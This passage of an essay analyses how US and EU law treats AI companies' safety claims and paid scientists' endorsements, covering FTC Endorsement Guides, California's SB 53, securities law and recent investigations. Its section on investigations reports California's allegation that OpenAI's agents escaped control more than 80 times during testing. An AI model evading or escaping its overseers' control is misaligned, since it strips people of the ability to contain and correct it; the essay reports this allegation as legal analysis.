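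The rules are less clear on whether the company must disclose the fee. In the FTC's closest example, a physician praises an anti-snoring product in a television advertisement. Viewers would expect the physician to receive a reasonable fee, so the advertiser doesn't have to mention it. If the physician owned part of the company, the advertiser would have to disclose that. If the company paid the physician to post the same praise on social media, the post would have to disclose the connection. A launch announcement falls between the television advertisement and the social media post. Many readers probably take a quoted professor for an outsider, which favors disclosure.

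The FTC would have a harder case if the professor had only called the safeguards "encouraging". US law generally tolerates praise that is too vague for a reasonable buyer to treat as a factual claim, though that vagueness also makes the remark poor evidence.

A company might cover a scientist's flight and hotel for a visit to its offices without paying a fee, and the scientist might then post that its safety team is excellent. The Guides don't mention travel, but their category of "other benefits" seems broad enough to include it. They also describe a toolmaker that sends a woodworking influencer an expensive lathe, hoping for favorable videos. If many viewers wouldn't realize that the lathe was free, the influencer should tell them, and the toolmaker should remind the influencer to do so and check that they did.

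The scientist could comply by writing "the company paid for my flight and hotel" in the post itself. The Guides don't clearly require the scientist to add that the company chose the itinerary, although readers need to know this too.

Whether the post is promotional at all is harder to decide. A shopper who gets a free bag of dog food through a general coupon offer and then praises it online is not an endorser, because the manufacturer neither asked for a review nor led the shopper to think it expected one. A scientist who came to give confidential criticism and later posted unprompted praise would be in a similar position. But if the company reposted the praise, that would be marketing, and the company should disclose the trip.

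An AI company might hire a laboratory to design and run tests of whether its model helps with cyberattacks, then announce that "independent testing" found a low risk. The FTC gives a very similar example, in which a drug company pays for outside research. The drug company must disclose its funding when it advertises the findings, even though the researchers controlled the study.

The AI company might cite another example, in which a paper manufacturer pays a nonprofit a reasonable fee to evaluate its paper and award a seal. The manufacturer doesn't have to disclose the fee, because consumers expect companies to pay for certification. The comparison looks weak today, since there is no familiar AI safety seal. It could become stronger as companies hire auditors under the White House accord, because the duty to disclose payment shrinks as more people expect companies to pay their auditors.

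In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, a company's right to review the expert's work reduced trust more than a large fee did. The Guides never mention this right, so a company could argue that disclosing payment is enough.

The Guides also do little to stop a company from quoting only the experts who approve. They treat a retailer's suppression of negative customer reviews as misleading, but that rule doesn't cover experts' opinions. To challenge a company that consulted twenty scientists and accurately quoted the only one who approved, the FTC would have to argue that the announcement as a whole misleads people about what experts think.

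### When is a safety statement advertising?

A system card may be a technical document, a sales pitch and a message to regulators at once. If a company repeats the card's conclusions on a product page, that page is probably advertising, but it is less clear whether the card itself is. Testimony to a legislature is the hardest to regulate, because the US Constitution gives political speech and petitions to the government more protection than advertising.

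The FTC evidently thinks section 5 protects more people than shoppers, even though its definition of an endorsement depends on what consumers are likely to believe, which seems to leave out messages written only for investors. One of the FTC's examples of deception is buying fake social media followers to impress investors.

The best-known case on this question involved Nike. In the 1990s, critics accused its suppliers of mistreating workers. Nike commissioned the former diplomat Andrew Young to visit factories, publicized his favorable report, and defended its practices in press releases and letters to universities. The activist Marc Kasky sued under California's unfair competition law. In 2002, the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 that Nike's factual statements about its own operations were commercial speech, even though they were part of a public debate. The US Supreme Court took the case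 but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and the parties settled. An AI company's factual claims about how it tests its models could therefore count as commercial speech in California, but the question remains open nationally.

### Other laws on safety claims

| Law | Statements it covers | Who can be liable |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk, to any audience | AI developers |
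| US securities law | Statements that matter to investors | Companies, executives and some named experts |
| EU unfair-practices law | Commercial claims aimed at consumers | Businesses and people acting for them |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies whether or not a statement counts as advertising. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its own safety framework. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.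 A false claim about an age check would fall outside this definition.

Large developers must also report the involvement of any outside evaluators in their catastrophic risk assessments. A company could presumably describe that involvement without revealing who paid.

Amendments to the law exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* specifies that this limit applies to each violation. For a large AI company, bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine. The exemption should at least make companies less inclined to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk altogether.

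A company that repeated a professor's mistaken reassurance could claim it had relied on the professor in good faith. That claim would be much weaker if the company had withheld its own failed tests from the professor.

Outsiders have already used the law's requirements to challenge a company. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation doesn't prove a violation, but the law makes companies publish their frameworks, so outsiders can check a company's conduct against them.

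Securities law became directly relevant to AI safety claims when Anthropic went public. Investors can sue over material falsehoods or misleading omissions in the document a company files to sell shares, and fraud rules also cover statements made elsewhere. If the filing quotes or summarizes an expert's report and names the expert, the company generally needs the expert's written consent, and the expert can then be liable for that part. A scientist would probably be more careful with such a passage than with a quotation for a product page.

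In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a securities filing can still mislead investors if the filing omits important facts about how the speaker formed that opinion. By that reasoning, a company that had hardly tested its models could mislead investors by saying "we believe our models are safe."

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims and omissions that would affect an average consumer's decisions. It specifically forbids businesses from falsely claiming that a public or private body has endorsed a product, and from paying for promotional media coverage without disclosing the payment. The directive protects consumers, so it wouldn't normally cover a briefing for officials.

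### What journals and conferences ask for

Scientists face stricter disclosure rules when they publish in a medical journal than when they praise a company on its website. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks authors to list all support for the work itself, however old, and other relevant ties from the previous 36 months. Its form covers consulting fees, travel, advisory boards and stock. The committee also recommends that authors describe the funder's role in the study and in the decision to publish, which could reveal a funder's right to review the work.

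AI conferences require less disclosure. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has authors disclose their funding and competing interests in the final paper, but the anonymous version that reviewers see omits them. ICML and ICLR have traditionally left authors to name their funders in the acknowledgments. None of these rules apply to a social media post or a quotation in a launch announcement.

### The investigations so far

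The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and sought marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The marketing materials might contain scientists' endorsements, but no public report indicates that the FTC asked about endorsements. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26.

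The investigation may also involve evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites a CBS News report that the agency planned to request information from METR. The FTC may only want to know what METR learned about the companies, so the planned request doesn't mean that it suspects METR of anything.

The FTC may examine warnings about AI safety as well as reassurances. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said AI firms are trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

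In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's Office filed the suit, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state relies on public nuisance law and the unfair competition law that Kasky used against Nike. In the complaint's introduction, the state attacks OpenAI's own assurances and doesn't mention endorsements by outside scientists.

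Other states have sued OpenAI over what it told its users. Florida accused the company in June of falsely assuring people that ChatGPT was safe, Fortune reported, and a group of state attorneys general made similar claims in October. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

### How often disclosures are missing

Experts often fail to disclose payments even when the rules are clear. In *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (2009), Okike and colleagues compared what doctors disclosed at a conference of orthopedic surgeons with payment records from five makers of artificial hips and knees. The doctors had disclosed 71 percent of all the payments and 79 percent of those directly related to their presentations. The most common reason they gave for not disclosing a payment was that it was unrelated to the topic.

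Compliance is worse on social media. In 2024, the European Commission and national authorities reported on a check of 576 influencers. Nearly all of them posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently labeled it as advertising.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for scientists who endorse AI companies. Okike and colleagues could check the doctors' disclosures only because the manufacturers had published their payments under legal settlements with the US government. AI companies don't have to publish what they pay scientists, so an undisclosed payment is likely to go unnoticed unless someone leaks it.
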